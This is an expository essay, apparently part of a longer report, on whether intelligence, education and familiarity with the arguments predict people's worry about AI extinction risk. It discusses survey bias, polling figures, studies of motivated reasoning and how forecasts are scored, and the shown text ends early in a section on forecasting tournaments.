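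The same analysis would be right if the question were whether more intelligent people draw different conclusions from the same arguments. Researchers who want to answer both questions have to record what people have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of AI professionals designed partly to measure their familiarity with safety research.

Controlling for reading can also create a false link. Able people might read about AI out of curiosity, while others read about it only once something has frightened them. Among readers, the less able would then be more worried, just as in the forum. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Those who had thought a lot about the question gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. Thinking may have made them worry,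 but the survey paper notes that people may also think a lot about AI because they are already concerned.

A person's field raises the same difficulty as reading, since able people may be more likely to study computer science and then hear about AI risk from colleagues. Membership of a community such as LessWrong is worse, because both ability and worry may lead people to join. Controlling for membership means comparing members with members, which brings back the bias in the forum example. (Members also copy opinions from each other, so a thousand of them are not a thousand independent opinions.)

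Controlling for education can remove part of the effect of intelligence, because able people stay in education longer. But schooling also raises test scores and may change opinions, so it could explain some of the correlation if it isn't controlled for. It is best to report the correlation both with and without the control.

Family background also affects both schooling and ability, and researchers can control for much of it by comparing siblings. *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders*, a study of a total population of men, found that lower ability was associated with more mental disorder even between brothers, so family circumstances are unlikely to explain the link. Nobody seems to have used sibling comparisons to study views on AI risk.

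### Who answers the survey

People who think AI might kill everyone have a reason to work on AI safety, so a survey of safety researchers will find high estimates whether or not the danger is real. Surveys of AI researchers in general have a less obvious problem, because people who find the subject silly may not reply. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reports a survey about when human-level AI will arrive, quotes a conference speaker who refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Of 28 randomly chosen non-respondents who were then pressed to take part, three did. Their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected human-level AI later, but three answers are too few to show much.

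Only 15% of the people contacted for the 2023 survey of AI researchers took it. Critics argue that a response rate this low can't rule out serious bias, especially on such a divisive subject, and some medical journals normally require at least 60%. The invitation also named some of the organisers and linked to their earlier surveys, so recipients could have found out that the questions would cover extinction.

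The organisers had tried to prevent this kind of bias. They described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and they offered $50 because paid invitations had got a substantially higher response rate in a pilot. About 95% of those who began answering reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions on extinction. The organisers also looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted.

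Earlier surveys in the series included similar checks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country between 406 respondents and 399 non-respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported that respondents to a related 2019 survey were less cited and more likely to work in universities than non-respondents.

None of these checks could show what the non-respondents thought about AI, and the best evidence on that is indirect. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics by the survey's organisers, gives separate results for respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about AI, and their median estimate of the risk was still 5%. This is good evidence against the claim that activists produced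 the median. It is weaker evidence against the claim that dismissive researchers stayed away, since a dismissive researcher may also have thought little about the subject.

The possible error is large. In the survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. If such people were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be about 23%. The actual difference in response rates was probably smaller, because the invitation was so vague.

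A tendency for worried people to respond more often matters less for the link between ability and worry than for the level of worry. If worried people are twice as likely to respond at every level of ability, the two products in the rule for entry rates are equal, and the survey will not show a link that isn't there. It can show a false link if the effect of worry on response rates varies with ability. Suppose that 20% of less able researchers respond whatever they think, but the ablest are busy, and 20% of them respond if they are worried and 10% if they aren't. Ability will then seem to go with worry even if the two are unrelated. Ability can certainly affect who takes part. *Mental health in UK Biobank* notes that good cognition was one predictor of whether people filled in the study's mental health questionnaire.

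### A better test

A good study would begin with a probability sample, drawing names at random from a list of nearly all adults so that each person had a known chance of being invited. The researchers would pay people to take part, say as little as possible about the topic beforehand, and follow up a random group of those who didn't reply. Everyone would take an ability test covering several kinds of reasoning. Each person would then answer a randomly chosen wording of the AI risk question, and one of the wordings wouldn't ask for a number.

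The researchers would also register their analysis by publishing the plan before they see the data. With three ways to score ability, four wordings, three ways to handle the percentages and a choice about whether to control for education, they could run 72 different analyses. If ability and worry were unrelated, three or four would on average still be significant at the 5% level by chance. A researcher who hoped for a particular answer might report only those.

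The number of people needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at that level is about

n = (2.80 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 - r)).

For r = 0.1, z is 0.1003 and n is about 780, assuming perfect measurement. With the reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 used earlier, a true correlation of 0.1 would show up as 0.07, and the study would need about 1,600 people.

Claims about intelligence and AI risk are usually about people with very high IQs, but even a random sample of 1,600 people would include only about 36 with an IQ above 130. To learn more about this group, researchers could first give a short ability test to a much larger random sample. They could then invite all the high scorers and a random fraction of the rest, and weight the answers to match the population's proportions. They would have to choose people by score alone, before asking anyone about AI.

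## What surveys show about ability and worry

Nobody seems to have published a study that gave people a reasoning test, whether a full IQ test or a short test of cognitive reflection or numeracy, and also asked them for the probability that AI causes human extinction. The correlation between ability and estimated AI extinction risk in the general population is therefore unknown.

*What's really true about intelligence and IQ?* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) used Clearer Thinking's tests of 3,691 people to check 40 claims about intelligence, none of which concerned AI. With that many people, one question about AI would probably have revealed a correlation as small as 0.05. More intelligent participants held more socially progressive views, wanted stricter gun laws and were less impressed by pseudo-profound nonsense, but those findings don't imply any particular view of AI. The study also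 found almost no correlation between IQ and neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset. PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* reports that neurotic people take a more negative view of AI's effect on the world. So if an anxious temperament explains part of the worry about AI, that part should be about equally common at every level of intelligence.

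Other researchers have tested people's ability and studied their trust in AI, but not their views on its dangers. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) used a cognitive reflection test with little arithmetic to study who believes an AI's predictions of their own behaviour. Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds* describes experiments in which people with high fluid intelligence (skill at unfamiliar problems) relied less on an AI's help and overruled it more often when it was wrong. Someone who keeps catching an AI's mistakes might decide it is too weak to be dangerous, or that nobody should trust it with anything important.

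The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from people's education, their own ratings of how much they know about AI, and their familiarity with the arguments about AI risk.

### Education

More intelligent people tend to stay in education longer, so if intelligence strongly affected views of AI, people with more education should view AI differently from people with less.

Clearer Thinking looked for such differences in October 2025. Travis M., in *Study Report*, describes how 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI, from deepfakes and job losses to superintelligence, on a scale from 0 to 4. People who worried about one problem tended to worry about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48, so the researchers averaged each person's ratings into an overall score. They then tried to predict the score from 12 traits, including education, self-rated knowledge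 of AI, age, income and religiosity. Women were slightly more concerned than men, and spiritual people slightly more than others. Education did not predict concern. (Nor did politics, though by September 2026 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).)

All 12 traits together explained 8% of the variance in concern, and 12 irrelevant traits would have explained about 3% by chance. No single trait can explain more than all 12 together, so education's correlation with concern in this sample was at most √0.08, or 0.28. The concern score averages 16 ratings that correlate at 0.48, which gives it a reliability of about 0.94, so noise in the score doesn't explain why the 8% is so low.

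The result is weaker evidence about intelligence. Suppose intelligence correlates with concern at 0.2 and with education at 0.5, and education has no effect of its own. Education would then correlate with concern at only 0.1, and a survey of 403 people would miss a correlation that small about half the time. The overall score also covers much more than extinction. A typical concern shares only about half its variance with the average of all 16, so a person could be unusually worried about superintelligence and still have an ordinary score.

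Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 US adults in April 2023 and asked about worry and extinction separately. Daily worry about AI differed little between demographic groups, though people with no education beyond high school were slightly more likely not to worry at all. On extinction, Rethink Priorities highlighted an age difference, with older people less likely to think that AI might cause it. Worry was tied less closely to expecting extinction than to expecting AI to do more harm than good, which is a reason not to treat worry as a substitute for an extinction estimate.

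In polls from 2026, whether more educated people were more worried about AI depended on the question. Less educated voters were more concerned about AI taking their jobs, according to The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), and about 40% of those with a high school education or less were very concerned. In a poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (2026), 32% of college graduates expected AI's effect on the economy as a whole to be more negative than positive, compared with 29% of all adults, a gap small enough to be chance. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* (2026) found that graduates were also more likely to say AI benefits them personally. These answers probably depend on people's jobs at least as much as on how well they reason, and none of them is about extinction.

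One comparison of views on extinction risk goes against the idea that the most able people worry most. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites two polls that used the Center for AI Safety's statement word for word. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2024, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. Harvard students have far higher test scores than the average voter, but they are also much younger, and they answered a different pollster in a different year. At the public talk on AI risk at Harvard in March 2026, 93% of the audience agreed with the same statement before the talk began, so who attends clearly matters more than any connection with Harvard.

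Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, cites the Forecasting Research Institute's figures. A group of 912 college graduates put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%. Experts on other existential risks also gave 2%, and AI experts gave 3%. The public sample included only graduates, so the survey can't show whether people without a degree would have answered differently. The difference between 2% and 3% is tiny compared with the effect of asking for the answer as "1 in X".

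### Self-rated knowledge

Clearer Thinking's participants also rated their own knowledge of AI, and these ratings had a rank correlation of -0.06 with concern. With 403 people, the true correlation is probably between about -0.16 and 0.04. That is fairly good evidence that Americans who consider themselves well informed about AI are not much more worried than the rest. It is weak evidence about experts, because only ten participants claimed to be one. Four of those ten claimed to be world-class, so the self-ratings may be unreliable.

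Self-rated knowledge also correlates with other traits. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, college graduates, people with high incomes and younger men were more likely to report a working knowledge of AI. Women worry slightly more than men, so if men tend to claim more knowledge, that alone would produce a negative correlation between self-rated knowledge and concern.

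Work experience is harder to exaggerate than knowledge. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology will end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans. They were also more likely to be unconcerned, by 51% to 45%, because fewer of them had no opinion. Working in the industry seems to have made people more likely to have an opinion without moving them towards either side.

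### When most people are worried

In September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An earlier YouGov poll of 20,810 adults found 46% concerned. Some of the difference may come from the wording, since YouGov asked whether AI "will cause the end of the human race", a stronger claim than Quinnipiac's. But worry has probably grown too. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) repeated a 2021 question and found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life had risen from 37% to 52%.

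Fewer people count as worried when the question is stricter. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% of respondents in a Politico poll from the same month as Quinnipiac's thought that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. A researcher could describe 17%, 37% or 63% of this sample as worried. People who worry about AI also may not act on it. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought human extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

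When most people are worried about AI, a worried majority among intelligent people is unremarkable. Suppose that 73% of the public is worried. Among people two standard deviations above average in intelligence, about 85% would be worried if intelligence and worry correlated at 0.2, and 73% would be if the correlation were zero. Most of them would be worried in both cases, so we need to compare them with everybody else to learn whether intelligence is related to worry.

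### Familiarity with the arguments

The Harvard talk provides a small test of the claim that anyone who studied the case for AI risk would become worried. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. A Harvard physicist then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes. The organisers matched 89 people's answers from before and after the event and asked how much they had already heard or read about the arguments.

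| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 points |

Hearing the arguments made newcomers more worried, at least for the evening. If that increase usually lasts, people who already knew the arguments should have arrived with higher estimates of the risk than the newcomers, but they did not. By the end, the newcomers' estimates were higher than everyone else's, and the correlation between familiarity and estimated risk was -0.25. The newcomers may have been persuaded too easily, or felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. It is also possible that familiarity does raise worry in general and that the event hid this, because people who knew little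 about the subject were unlikely to come unless something had already worried them.

Experts who are more familiar with the arguments about AI risk tend to worry more. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. They rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

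Field describes two clusters of opinion. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. These may not be two separate camps, because a single scale running from unworried to worried would produce the same correlations between the statements. Many experts seem to be somewhere in the middle. In the sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

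One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. About 63% of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name. Experts who knew it better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (r = -0.23). Familiarity with the term accounted for about 5% of the variance in agreement, and with 111 people the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from -0.40 to -0.05. Another term, "scalable oversight", refers to methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of the experts who knew it well or fairly well, 15% thought that people can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

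Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the safety literature. But the correlation between knowing that literature and worrying about AI could equally well arise because worried people have more reason to read it than people who find the worry silly.

The safety researchers in Field's sample could have produced most of the correlation by themselves. There were at most about ten of them, mainly from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field also took part in. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. That puts them about 1.45 standard deviations below everybody else. If they also knew the term "instrumental convergence" 1.5 standard deviations better than everybody else, which seems likely for people who work on AI safety, the correlation across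 the whole sample would be

-(0.093 × 0.907 × 1.45 × 1.5) ≈ -0.18,

where 0.093 is their share of the sample and 0.907 is everyone else's. This would be so even if knowing the term made no difference at all among the other experts. Nearly everyone who chooses a career in AI safety is both worried and well read, so including a few of them almost guarantees a link between worry and knowledge.

An experiment within the survey avoids this problem because it randomly assigned each expert one of four short texts to read. Three warned about the dangers of AI or of new technology in general, and the fourth was a news article about AI that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change could have been due to chance, and the different texts had similar effects. If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should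 have had more effect than the news article. However, a text that takes less than five minutes to read is a weak treatment, and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey.

Whether more knowledgeable experts worry more also depends on the kind of knowledge. The most concerned participants in Field's survey were slightly less familiar with machine learning terms such as "Markov random fields". People learn the vocabulary of whatever they work on, so this doesn't show that worried experts don't understand the technology, just as lower familiarity with safety terms doesn't show that sceptics don't understand the danger. Neither list of terms tests reasoning, and nearly everyone in the sample would probably do well on a test that did.

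### Surveys of online communities

Even a strong link between intelligence and worry would be hard to see in LessWrong's surveys or in surveys of readers of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, which attracts a similar audience, though these seem the obvious places to look for a direct answer. If members of these groups vary half as much in intelligence as the public does, a correlation of 0.3 in the population shrinks to about 0.155 among them, and relying on self-reported IQs shrinks it again to 0.08 at most. Detecting that reliably would take more than 1,000 reported IQs, far more than the 2012 LessWrong survey collected.

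A larger correlation in one of these surveys would be just as hard to interpret, because it could come from who joins the forum. A survey of LessWrong could still show whether its more intelligent members are more worried, provided that they took a proper intelligence test.

### Language models as a parallel case

AI systems can also answer surveys, and researchers can test their abilities much more thoroughly than a person's. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of the models gave figures between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. In 88% of their answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

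More expensive models gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models costing $0.03 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) to 13.2% for models costing $16. The estimated odds doubled while the price rose about 500-fold. If price stands for capability, this looks like a machine version of the claim that intelligent people worry more about AI.

But price is a loose proxy for capability. It also depends on how efficiently a model runs, how much profit the developer wants and what competitors charge, so two equally capable models can have very different prices. Kauk controlled for release date, which deals with one problem, that an old model may cost more than a better new one. Two other signs of capability showed no such pattern. Newer models are generally more capable, but they did not give higher estimates. Letting the same model reason for longer usually helps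 it with hard problems, but this barely changed its estimate, though it raised the top of the range it considered plausible.

The models may also be repeating what people have written. Their training data probably included the published results of the survey from which Kauk took the question. 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, and others may have relied on such sources without saying so. Developers also train models to answer sensitive questions in certain ways. Shared training data would explain why the models agree much more closely than people do, and it makes 241 similar answers much weaker evidence than 241 independent ones. It could also explain the effect of price, if larger and more expensive models reproduce the published estimates more accurately or are more influenced by famous people's warnings about AI.

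Kauk proposes two ways to find out. One is to measure capability by the models' scores on standard tests instead of by price. The other is to train models on text with all published estimates of the risk removed, and see whether the more capable models still give higher estimates.

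## Whether able reasoners agree more on contested questions

People who reason well get more factual questions right, so they should agree more often. But on some subjects that divide political or religious groups, American surveys have found that the most knowledgeable people disagree the most. If AI risk is one of these subjects, intelligence may predict how firmly people hold their group's view, but not which view they hold.

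### Climate change and evolution

In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (2012), Kahan, Peters and colleagues asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, and tested their numeracy and knowledge of basic science. People with higher scores were very slightly less worried (r = -0.05 for science knowledge and -0.09 for numeracy). If people were unworried because they couldn't follow the science, those with higher scores should have been more worried.

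Two groups within these averages showed opposite trends. "Egalitarian communitarians", who want more equality and more collective action, rated climate change 7.4 on average. "Hierarchical individualists", who respect traditional rank and dislike interference in people's choices, rated it 3.15. Higher scores on the combined test went with slightly more worry in the first group (r = 0.08) and slightly less in the second (r = -0.12), so the groups were furthest apart among the highest scorers. The same happened with nuclear power. But the effect was small. The correlations imply that the gap of about four points was only around one point wider among people one standard deviation above the average score than among those one standard deviation below.

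Kahan and colleagues suggest that people benefit from believing what their friends believe. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about climate change may lose the goodwill of coworkers, and so may an English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. Neither person's opinion can change the climate. Both therefore have a reason to find evidence for their group's view and explain away evidence against it, and people who are good at interpreting evidence do this better.

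Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked for the same pattern on six topics in a large national survey. People with more education or science knowledge were more politically divided on stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change, though the climate analysis included only 141 people. They were not more divided on nanotechnology or genetically modified food, which had caused controversy but had not become part of the wider conflict between liberals and conservatives.

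Disagreement can grow even while knowledge moves people towards the truth on average. In the same survey, people who knew more science were more likely to accept evolution. But the published coefficients imply that each extra right answer on the 11-point science test raised the odds of accepting it by about 24% among the most liberal respondents and not at all among the most conservative (assuming that the average respondent was near the middle of the political scale).

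Motivated reasoning is one possible cause of this polarisation, but Drummond and Fischhoff note that educated people may simply know better which side their group has taken, or may be more confident in opinions they would have held anyway. Confidence would explain why people who merely think they know a lot about science are also more polarised.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

Surveys can't distinguish between these explanations, so Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, ran an experiment. They gave 1,111 American adults some invented data and asked what it showed. One version described a trial of a skin cream:

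| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The right answer is that the cream made rashes worse, because people who did not use it were more likely to get better. Participants did not see the last column. Without it, the cream looks effective, because most people who used it got better, and they outnumbered those who got better without it (223 to 107).

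Another version used the same numbers, but the rows were cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns, and the columns were cities where crime fell or rose. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the right answer. A liberal might therefore see data showing that the ban cut crime, as liberals tend to believe, or data showing that it increased crime.

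Participants got the problem wrong 59% of the time. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% got the skin cream question right but only 57% got the gun question right. Politics made no meaningful difference to answers about the cream. On guns, highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it fit their political views than when it didn't. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points.

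Kahan and colleagues think numerate people did the full calculation only when they disliked the obvious answer. A numerate liberal who glanced at the table and thought the ban had increased crime would look again, work out the percentages and find that it had cut crime. If the obvious answer was that the ban had cut crime, the same liberal would accept it and be wrong. Less numerate people had the same preferences but often couldn't do the calculation that would have supported their side. The evidence that numeracy widened the gap was not very precise, though, because the 20-point difference (45 versus 25) had a margin of error of 16 points.

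### Different prior beliefs

A result that conflicts with people's politics usually also conflicts with what they already believe about the facts. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) argues that the experiment can't separate the effects of these two conflicts. Even when politics isn't involved, people examine surprising claims more sceptically, and this is often sensible.

Suppose Anna is 80% confident that a study of gun bans will find less crime, but her first glance at the table suggests that it found more. If her first glances at such tables are right 60% of the time, Bayes' rule lowers her odds from 4:1 to 4:1.5. She should still be 73% confident that the study found less crime, so she has good reason to check. Someone who expected the study to find more crime would have much less reason to check. Checking also helps numerate people more, because they are more likely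 to get the calculation right. Numeracy could therefore widen the gap between the two sides even if nobody cared which side won.

*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* makes a similar objection to this kind of experiment. *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021) proposes that better reasoners rely more on their prior beliefs about the topic but no more on their political identity.

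To allow for prior beliefs, Tappin and colleagues asked Americans how likely 16 political statements were to be true. After each answer, participants saw the word "true" or "false", knowing that this hint was right two times out of three. Later they judged the statements again. Someone who began at 60% and saw "true" should have moved to 75%, because the hint doubles the odds. People who scored higher on the cognitive reflection test came closer to the answers given by Bayes' rule, and showed little sign of favouring their own party more than lower scorers did. However, the task was much simpler than judging a real argument. Participants had no methods to criticise, and a clever partisan would have the greatest advantage when criticising methods.

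People who criticise unwelcome evidence may still learn from it. Tappin and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment in which women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical than other people of research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women. These women still became substantially more worried about getting the disease.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Most attempts to repeat the numeracy result have failed. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists six failures, three mixed results and one independent success, in Australia. The original researchers had argued that small or unrepresentative samples might explain such failures, so Stagnaro and colleagues ran their own attempt on a probability sample of 2,355 Americans. One of the original researchers had confirmed beforehand that the sample would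 be representative enough.

The researchers asked about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. People were 9 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, and accounting for prior beliefs changed this little. But numeracy helped people by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the gap was 19 points among less numerate people and 2 points among more numerate people. This is the opposite of the original pattern, although the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

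In *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) gave the skin cream and gun problems to 1,000 Americans recruited online. Numeracy increased the effect of people's prior beliefs about the topic, but not the effect of their political identity. This fits the prior-beliefs explanation, though the researchers registered their plan only after analysing the first 429 participants. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans on tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns in a sample of 1,114.

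Whether or not numeracy makes the bias worse, people do judge evidence more accurately when it supports their ideology, and the bias seems to be larger when the evidence is hard to interpret. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) showed British participants tables about whether Muslim prayer rooms increase support for extremism. Participants were more often right when the correct answer fitted their ideology. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it greatly. In *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) found that people with higher cognitive ability were generally better at telling true news from false, even when the truth contradicted their own position. On some topics, however, higher ability made judgements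 more partisan, and more complex topics produced more motivated reasoning. AI extinction risk is a very complex topic, and researchers can't reduce bias about it by showing people the correct percentage, because no one knows what it is.

### Favouring one's own side

Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence in favour of what one already thinks. Most research on whether intelligence reduces it has used university students, who vary less in ability than the public. Students asked to argue both sides of a question usually write more arguments for their own side, and the more intelligent students favour their side just as much.

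In another experiment, participants read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other participants read that an American car, the Ford Explorer, was just as dangerous, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. The bias was equally large among people above and below the median in intelligence.

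More intelligent people are better at setting aside their own opinions when the instructions tell them to, but they don't seem any more likely than others to notice on their own that they should. Together with Stagnaro and colleagues' result, this suggests that intelligence usually leaves the bias about the same size but makes people more accurate overall. The evidence for this conclusion is better than the evidence that intelligent people are the most biased.

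Ability can also predict which view a person takes. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found very little partisan disagreement on a wide range of contentious scientific issues, and better reasoners generally held more pro-science beliefs. Those issues had scientific evidence for people to agree with, but AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction, so better reasoners have no equivalent answer to converge on.

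### Party and worry about AI

Group loyalty can affect views on AI risk only if groups have taken sides on it. Kahan and colleagues stress that groups rarely take sides on an issue, and they expect better reasoners to reach better conclusions when groups haven't. For example, Americans don't divide by party over antibiotics or the radiation from mobile phones.

Politics didn't predict concern about AI in Clearer Thinking's October 2025 survey, so AI looked more like mobile phones than climate change. By September 2026, Democrats in YouGov's poll were 24 percentage points more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious. The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't prove that opinion has polarised. If concern follows a bell curve, YouGov's gap is about 0.6 standard deviations. The gap between the two cultural groups on climate change was about 1.25, though researchers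 had picked those groups for their contrasting values. YouGov asked about AI's risks in general, which include job losses, so the party gap may not extend to the risk of extinction.

Nobody seems to have tested whether the party gap on AI extinction risk is wider among people who reason better.

Polarisation could also produce a misleading overall correlation. Suppose that a share w of people belong to a worried group, in which worry rises by b standard deviations for each standard deviation of ability. In the other group it falls by the same amount. If the groups are equally able on average, the correlation between ability and worry in the whole population is

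r = w × b - (1 - w) × b = (2w - 1) × b.

With b = 0.2 and groups of equal size, r is zero, so a survey would seem to show that ability is unrelated to views on AI. If 90% of people belong to the worried group, r is 0.16 and abler people seem to favour worry; if 90% belong to the unworried group, r is -0.16. Ability would therefore correlate with whichever view was more popular, even if that view was wrong. Researchers can detect this by calculating the correlation separately within each group.

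Cancelling of this kind probably doesn't explain why education didn't predict concern in Clearer Thinking's survey. Politics didn't predict concern there either, so for the two trends to cancel, educated Democrats would have had to be more worried than educated Republicans, with the reverse true among less educated people. That is possible, but there is no particular reason to expect it.

### The camps in the AI debate

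Political parties may matter less to AI researchers and forum members than the camps within the AI debate. Someone at an AI safety organisation who decided the danger was negligible might lose a job and a circle of friends. An engineer at an AI company who decided the work might kill everyone would face a similar problem. Like the refinery worker, most of them would have little effect on the outcome by changing their minds. The incentive to agree with their camp is weaker for a few prominent people, such as the heads of AI companies, whose opinions could affect how safely the technology develops.

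Loyalty's effect on opinion is harder to show among people in AI camps than among party supporters. Few people become Republicans because of their views on climate change, so a researcher can measure party and opinion separately. But many people join an AI camp because of what they already believe about AI. Field's two clusters of experts, for instance, are defined by their opinions, so they aren't evidence that belonging to a group causes those opinions. When capable forecasters debate AI risk without persuading each other, different prior beliefs could explain the result just as well as loyalty.

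Nobody seems to have run the gun-control experiment with these camps, but it would be easy to adapt. The table could compare companies that did and did not adopt a safety rule, and the columns could show whether they had more or fewer accidents with AI. Researchers would first ask participants what they expected such a study to find, then randomly swap the headings. They could measure loyalty by asking participants how many of their friends share their view of AI and whether their income depends on it. If people with close ties to a camp favoured its preferred answer more than equally convinced outsiders did, loyalty would be the likely reason.

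Finding enough participants would be difficult. With 1,111 people, the original experiment estimated the effect of numeracy on the partisan gap to within 16 points. Halving that margin would take roughly 4,400 people, four times as many, and far fewer than that work on AI safety or argue about it in public. A study of the camps could probably detect a large bias towards one's own side, but not show whether the bias grows with ability.

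## How well cognitive ability predicts forecasting accuracy

Forecasting tournaments can show whether able people's judgement responds to the facts, because participants give probabilities for events that soon happen or don't. People who do well on reasoning tests tend to forecast better. Estimates of the correlation range from about 0.1 to 0.7, depending on who took part, how thorough the tests were and what people had to forecast.

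### Scoring a forecast

Most tournaments use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens scores (1 - 0.8)² = 0.04. If the event doesn't happen, the same forecast scores 0.8² = 0.64. Lower is better, and someone who always says 0.5 always scores 0.25. (Some researchers add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every score.)

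The Brier score rewards honesty. Someone who believes that an event has probability p but reports q should expect a score of

p(1 - q)² + (1 - p)q² = p(1 - p) + (q - p)².

The last term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p. A person who believes the probability is 0.8 but reports 1 to look confident should expect a score of 0.20 instead of 0.16.

Comparing people by average scores is unfair if they answered different questions. Suppose Ben picks easy questions, on which most people score about 0.05, and averages 0.06. Carla picks hard ones, on which most people score about 0.30, and averages 0.22. Ben has the better (lower) average, although he did worse than most people on his questions and Carla did better than most on hers. Researchers usually correct for this by standardising, which means subtracting the average score on each question from a person's score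 and dividing by the standard deviation.

Accuracy also depends on when people forecast, because questions get easier as the deadline approaches. Someone who first forecasts an election the night before has seen polls that earlier forecasters had not. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, estimated how accuracy improves as the deadline nears and adjusted for this when comparing people. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues instead propose a Brier score that gives accuracy more weight as time passes.

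### Two years of questions about world politics

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started a forecasting tournament on world politics. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts from its first two years, which 743 people made about 199 events. The questions included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device in early 2012 and whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012.

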